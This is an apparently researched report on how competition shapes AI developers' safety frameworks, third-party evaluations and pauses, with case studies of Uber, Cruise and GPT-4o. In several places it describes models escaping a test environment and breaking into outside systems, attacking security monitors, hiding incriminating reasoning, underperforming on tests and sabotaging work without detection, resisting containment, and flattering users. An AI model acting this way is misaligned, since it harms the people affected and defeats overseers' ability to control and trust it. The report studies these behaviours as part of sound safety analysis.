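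Participation could also affect the scores, because a company that submits its own report can volunteer facts that researchers would not find. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on themselves, while the index's researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM, which does not compete to build the most capable models, scored highest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. That fits the evidence from garages and hospitals, where competition improved only what customers cared about. A bank buying a model has more reason to ask where the model's training data came from than a teenager using a chatbot does.

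In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight commitments the companies had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting models against theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have a good reason not to publish security details, so a low score could mean either that a company's protection is weak or that it hasn't disclosed what it does.

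### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers much more than a system card. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page report addresses misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report also covers a model that Anthropic had not released. In its reviews of the report, METR examines how much such a document can prove.

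Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first danger for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so the conclusion weakens as the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

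Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured. Jurkovic and colleagues had no wider access to the company's records, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence but could do little to check the evidence itself.

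METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. METR (2026) had also objected to the previous edition, published in February, finding in May that it did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

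Giving METR more access did not let the public check much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If so, competition makes safety claims harder to verify even when a company lets an evaluator in. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers have to rely on METR to judge whether it is genuine.

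METR in turn relies on companies for access. Chan told Axios that evaluators have to keep good relations with companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, but did neither, although the review was unflattering. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often other evaluators soften their findings to be invited back.

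### Did competition shorten the tests?

Between GPT-4 and o1-preview, the time for outside testing of OpenAI's models fell from months to days. Over the same period, rivals caught up with GPT-4, which would have increased the pressure to release quickly. But OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, and testers gained experience and better tools. o1-preview was also a different kind of model, built to reason through problems step by step. Statistical adjustment can't separate these causes with data from one company and so few releases.

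The time METR had to test OpenAI's models roughly tripled between September 2024 and August 2025, while Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all released strong models. This suggests that competition was not the main influence on testing time, which should otherwise have kept falling as rivals grew stronger. Competition may still have had an effect, because METR might have had even longer without it. The rise shows that a company can give testers more time while competing, at least when they had only six days to begin with.

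The company scorecards are even less useful for isolating a cause, because their questions and the companies they cover change between editions. Companies' written rules offer more direct evidence of motive. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors do.

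## Safety commitments revised while rivals advanced

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Both companies have since rewritten their safety frameworks so that some of their obligations depend on what their rivals do.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
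|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (2023) | If in the lead, delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | No release of a model that presents more than a "medium risk" (before April 2025) | If a rival lacks comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" (April 2025) |

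### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic repeated this public commitment in the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

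Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), completely rewritten in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends much stronger protections, including security against thieves backed by leading states, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

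An appendix lists situations in which Anthropic would still delay its most capable models. The last row of this table is not in the appendix and covers situations that are not in the other rows.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
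| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a "significant effort" to catch up |
| A rival is close behind and careless, or nobody can tell how careful it is | No |

Competitive pressure is likely to be strongest in the last situation, where Anthropic has promised least. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require good evidence about rivals, so Anthropic is freer to continue when it knows less about them. The first row resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

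### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
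- **Politics.** Governments had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Cost and difficulty.** One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

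Competition is only part of this explanation, because a monopolist could not meet an impossible security standard either. But a monopolist could wait until the standard became achievable, whereas a company with rivals expects to lose ground while it waits. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a coordination failure, which it calls a "collective action problem". It also says that the situation it fears, a careful developer pausing while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore loosened its promise in anticipation of that pressure.

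In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, issue a risk report every three to six months, and submit some of those reports to outside review. It says the goals are not hard commitments. These measures help outsiders notice dangers, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop when someone finds one. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and that month's version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has the appendix on competitors.

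Some earlier changes had no obvious link to rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, arguing that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve their tests. In May 2025, it decided that the security part of its stricter "ASL-3" standard need not cover sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk. These arguments may be sound, but the second change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated it.

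### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower, applying when another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical capabilities create unprecedented routes to it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

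OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can relax its rules, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has evidence about its rivals. On paper, OpenAI's default is safer, because the stricter rule stays in place when evidence is lacking.

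Before a release, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. When OpenAI takes rivals into account in this way, the framework does not require its safeguards to be more protective than theirs. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the document's clearer structure but argues that it is not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards do not specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

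### Rules at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A company's safety rule can depend on what its rivals release, even if the rule doesn't mention them. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to excerpts that METR collected in December 2025. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own enables nothing unique. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, but a rival's earlier release could keep the model below that threshold.

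Google DeepMind measures its first threshold for biological and similar weapons against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures its equivalent against the tools available in 2021. A competitor's new model doesn't change either baseline, but it could still affect what either company does once its own model crosses the threshold.

METR found that xAI's framework set conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. A clause letting xAI relax its commitments if rivals advanced would have had little effect on development, because xAI had never promised to stop training.

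Official rules can contain similar conditions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice, exempts a model from the main protections against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But it also means that when one company publishes a powerful model, other companies are required to do less to protect theirs.

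### How one lapse becomes permission for the next

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and C releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. A has a clause like OpenAI's, so it may lower its safeguards to 4 but must stay above C. B's rule requires only that it be no worse than its competitors, so it may go down to 3. The least careful company has then set the standard for all of them, even though A and B followed their own rules. OpenAI's clause also doesn't require it to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves.

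The condition that a company must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk offers limited protection if many companies use it. Suppose one company's model creates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe. Another company then relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.1 percentage points, which it could reasonably call insignificant. If ten companies do this in turn, each measuring its contribution against a baseline that includes the earlier increases, the risk doubles to 2%.

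Whether the risks add up like this depends on the type of danger. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so a second may make little difference. With accidents and loss of control, every poorly controlled model adds another chance of failure. The reasoning behind clauses that tie a company's safeguards to its rivals' conduct is therefore much stronger for misuse than for a model acting on its own. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all the risk categories the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

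### The case for not stopping alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the latest models. Many people in the industry agree that stopping alone is unrealistic. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that employees who signed the 2026 Pacing the Frontier petition wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from slowing down.

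The formal models only partly support this defence. In Gan's model, which assumes that all labs are equally careful, one lab's restraint still reduces the risk, though only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If the company that pauses is much more careful than those that overtake it, its pause could make the world more dangerous, as Anthropic fears. But any company can regard itself as the responsible one, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

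A dispute in early 2026 shows how quickly a rival can step in. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes how Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of those networks. However, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

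Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had only themselves to blame for the race because they had stalled meaningful regulation for years. In his view, the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a fair criticism of any company that cites competition to justify weakening a promise, though it applies less to one that has lobbied for binding rules. Anthropic says it has been advocating such rules and that progress has been slow.

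Promises that depend on rivals can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company holds back because it knows that the other will start racing if it doesn't. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could similarly give them a reason to show that they are careful, but only if they could prove it and believed that Anthropic would keep its promise.

### A race to the top

Anthropic hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which a careful company prompts its rivals to improve their safeguards. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's to block requests about biological weapons. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now also routinely publish system cards, though Reed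 and colleagues found important omissions in them.

OpenAI's 2025 framework provides direct evidence of copying. In its footnotes, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Good practice evidently spread in more than one direction. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a May 2024 summit to each publish one. Some of the twelve may therefore have been responding to governments more than to Anthropic.

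Voluntary frameworks also became a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. These laws are probably the most durable result of the race to the top, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when a rival catches up. But California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks while letting them define the thresholds. Because the frameworks are binding, companies have a reason to word them cautiously.

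The safety measures that spread most easily were fairly cheap. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Keeping a promise to stop development could cost far more. In December 2025, METR listed eight companies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic made its main promise to delay depend on its rivals. A careful leader can apparently get its rivals to write rules and run more tests, but there is much less evidence that it can get them to accept a long delay.

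### OpenAI paused while Anthropic did not

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The next month, OpenAI slowed its work for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The following table shows what OpenAI paused and what happened afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them gradually; paused some training for two weeks |
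| 7 August | Said that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
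| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing costs of the activity it covered. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls.

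Four days before that announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its August risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, since METR's best guess was also that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow its example by pausing.

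OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But when GPT-6 Astra came out, less than four weeks after the first warning about its abilities, OpenAI said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A leading company can evidently hold back some work for a few weeks and stay competitive, though this is little evidence about a pause of six months, during which a rival might release two new models.

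OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides setting an example. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. A company without these pressures might not have paused.

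### What followed the pause

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the framework, it had already warned that Astra might have reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the coming release by the strength of the company's own safeguards and did not invoke the clause about careless rivals.

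Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the tests. OpenAI based one test on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

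The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards, but Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which could make later problems harder to find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When instructed to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable everywhere.

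OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying a launch by a few weeks, which leaves most of the revenue intact, because cancelling a model gives up whatever it would have earned. OpenAI has since begun to let outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

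### Doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic had shifted to whether they should release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

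Keeping a model inside a company prevents customers from misusing it but does not remove every risk to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

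Secret models also make it harder to apply promises that depend on rivals' progress. Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and public releases cannot provide that evidence. If each company suspects that the other is hiding a better model, neither may ever be confident enough of its lead for such a promise to apply.

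Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. The accusations are serious, but the sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues. Their accounts show that some employees at both companies are concerned, but don't show how many share that concern or what they have told executives.

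## Cases where companies knew of a problem

After a serious accident, investigators can sometimes read a company's emails, policies and test results, which makes their findings easier to check than anonymous employees' fears. Unusually full records exist for two self-driving car crashes, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and the other a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023. The evidence on chatbots and image tools is thinner and comes mostly from companies, journalists and plaintiffs.

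### What would count as indifference

To show that a company was indifferent, an investigator has to establish what people knew when they made a decision. Four things need evidence:

- Someone in the company knew of a specific, serious problem before the decision.
- The warning reached a person who could act on it.
- That person had a workable alternative, such as a delay or a cheap fix.
- The company went ahead without a good-faith reason to think the danger small.

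If nobody knew of the problem, the company was ignorant. If the warning was held up before it reached the person in charge, the cause was slow bureaucracy. If that person considered the warning but wrongly judged the danger to be small, it was an honest misjudgement. All three can kill people, but they call for different remedies. Better testing helps against ignorance, for instance, but doesn't stop a manager from ignoring the results.

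The strength of the evidence also depends on its source. An official finding is usually the strongest, but it covers only what the agency set out to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, as it explains in its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A company's admission is strong evidence against it, though lawyers may have negotiated the wording. Press reports often rely on sources whom readers cannot question, and a claim in a lawsuit is an accusation until a court has tested it.

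### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software's classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and after each change it no longer used her earlier positions. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never correctly predicted her path.

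The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake fully just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

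The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

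The table sets out what people at Uber knew before the crash.

| What they knew | What Uber did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross away from crosswalks; Uber trained its operators for this with motorised dummies | Tested software that could not anticipate it, and relied on the operator | Official finding |
| Operators used their phones; Uber caught 18 between April 2017 and February 2018 | Retrained nine and dismissed nine, but rarely checked the cameras inside the cars | Official finding |
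| Some employees thought one operator per car was unsafe | Removed the second operator in autumn 2017 | Official finding for the removal, press reporting for the concerns |
| Cars were often in accidents, and some operators lacked proper training | Discussed the warning in a safety review after the fatal crash | Press reporting |

Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars is the best evidence of indifference. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded what the software did. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a New York Times report that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. The NTSB concluded that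 the change had left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to notice if she stopped watching the road.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had removed the interference by changing the frequency of its own radar, so there was a workable alternative to switching off Volvo's system. The NTSB does not establish whether Uber had looked for one before the crash.

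*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an email that operations manager Robbie Miller sent to executives and lawyers five days before Herzberg's death. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained. The warning reached people with power, but five days is a short time for a large company to investigate and respond, so their inaction could have been bureaucratic delay rather than indifference. Such delay does not explain the removal of the second operator about five months earlier.

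The NTSB also found that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk of automation complacency. Managers knew that operators broke the rule against using phones, but apparently regarded this as individual misconduct rather than a predictable effect of the job. They could have found out more, since cameras filmed every operator, but investigators found no sign that before the crash anyone had watched footage of the operator involved.

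### Was Uber racing?

Uber's self-driving cars were certainly behind Waymo's. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* relays figures from the New York Times, which had obtained internal documents. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, drove almost 5,600 miles for each time a human had to take over, while Uber was failing to reach a target of 13 miles. Waymo drove in California and Uber in Arizona, but different roads can hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

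The same reporting describes mounting pressure at Uber to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress top executives (Autofile, 2018). Morris adds that many observers thought Uber's future depended on the project, because it was losing huge sums and needed to stop paying drivers.

This is evidence that Uber was rushing, but not all of it concerns rivals. A company that loses money on every ride has a reason to rush even if no other company has the technology, and so do managers who want to impress their boss. The NTSB did not list competition among the causes of the crash. In November 2017, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development, which suggests that launching first was not its only concern.

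A slower schedule might well have saved Herzberg's life. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, six months newer than the car's. In the simulation, the car recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Estimates of what a delay could have prevented are rare, though this one comes from Uber itself.

### What Cruise knew before its crash

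On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Fortune reported that Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car was already in a lane where it could have stayed. An error in the car's map led it to look for another place to stop. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on.

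Evidence that Cruise knew of safety problems before the crash comes only from the press. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) quotes one former employee as saying that "these vehicles were not ready" and that they could not detect objects close to the ground. Another says that Cruise tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch and reduced or stopped the fleet over small issues. The complaint about detection resembles the fault in the crash, in which the car failed to detect a woman beneath it. But one anonymous recollection, made after the crash, does not show that anyone had warned management about that fault.

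The Intercept obtained internal documents for a separate report, which the Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* summarises. In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 miles per hour. Cruise knew of the problem and kept its cars on the street. According to Futurism, no child is known to have been hit. If The Intercept described the documents accurately, this looks more like indifference than anything in the record of the October crash, though it would have drawn much less attention without that crash.

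### What Cruise told the press and its regulators

What Cruise did after the crash is much better documented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published the resulting report. Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, so the report is not an official finding. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators or examine whether the cars were safe.

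| 3 October 2023 | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 3:45 am | An engineer reports, in a channel with 77 employees, that the car moved after the impact, and confirms that he thinks the woman was underneath |
| 6:00 am | A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss it and leave the company's public statement unchanged |
| From 9:05 am | Employees brief the mayor's office and regulators, playing a video but not mentioning the dragging |
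| 12:40 pm | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet; the chief executive and chief operating officer decide against it |
| Afternoon | The press team is still telling journalists that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman |

Cruise's treatment of the press meets every part of the standard for indifference. Senior leaders knew that the public account was incomplete and discussed whether to correct it. A correction would have embarrassed the company but done it no other harm. The head of communications wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", and his team kept giving reporters a statement that its senior members knew was false.

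Whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators is harder to judge. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise intended to let the video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections disrupted it in three meetings. The chief legal officer and a vice president briefed officials without knowing about the dragging, and a paralegal was mainly responsible for Cruise's written crash reports. This suggests a disorganised company, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Employees also discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that day, which would be strange if Cruise were trying to conceal it.

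In November 2024, Cruise made an admission that is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. It accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise left the dragging out of the report it filed the day after the crash and did not correct the omission in another report nine days later. The company agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case.

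The two accounts partly concern different acts. Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent rests heavily on the meetings and the video, which Cruise sent to the agency the same day, while the charge concerns the written report. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is not the same as a jury's verdict. But Cruise made the admission after prosecutors had seen Quinn Emanuel's findings and privileged documents, and the statement Cruise accepted includes intent. Confusion alone therefore no longer explains the false report well.

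The decision to keep the fleet running could have been an honest misjudgement. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, regarded the accident as extremely rare, and he and the chief operating officer thought the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall record. Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That is a reasonable argument that such crashes are rare, but a poor one for continuing to operate cars with a known fault while engineers work on a fix, because the next person under a car would be in the same danger.

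California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. The department said the company's omission had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. The omission came after the woman was injured, but it may have left the public exposed to the same fault for longer.

Competition is mainly background to this case. Mathews reports that Cruise offered paid driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did, that it had an internal target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and that one person recalled Vogt making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". In the hours after the crash, executives' messages were about bad headlines rather than competition. They wrote that they were "under siege" from the coverage, at a time when Cruise wanted to expand in the city.

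### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its final safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. The hurried tests were the company's own assessment of dangerous capabilities; outside experts had worked with versions of the model for much longer. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

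A later episode is better documented because OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

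By OpenAI's account, this was an honest misjudgement. The testers' warning was vague, the company had no test for flattery, and it reversed its decision quickly. But the trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a flattering model will do well in a test of what users like. New York's garages had the same problem with drivers who wanted a lenient inspection. A seller that measures only customer satisfaction learns nothing about harms that its customers enjoy or do not notice. OpenAI would have a much weaker claim to ignorance if it made the same mistake again.

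In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They claim that the company rushed GPT-4o out to beat a Google launch, and that its systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. He died two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

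Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. A court could order the company to produce internal documents, which could show what its staff knew. Until then, the claim that competition with Google shortened the tests is an allegation, though the Post's report of a fixed launch date is consistent with it.

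The 377 flags don't by themselves show that anyone in the company knew about that particular user, because software can flag a message that no employee reads. But a company that builds a detector has foreseen the danger, and if it arranges for nobody to act on the results, it has chosen not to know. Uber did much the same when it filmed its operators and rarely watched the footage.

### Meta's teenagers and chatbots

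In 2023, Massachusetts sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that the company knew from its own research that its products significantly harmed teenage users, hid this and misled the public for profit. CeSIA uses the case to illustrate corporate indifference.

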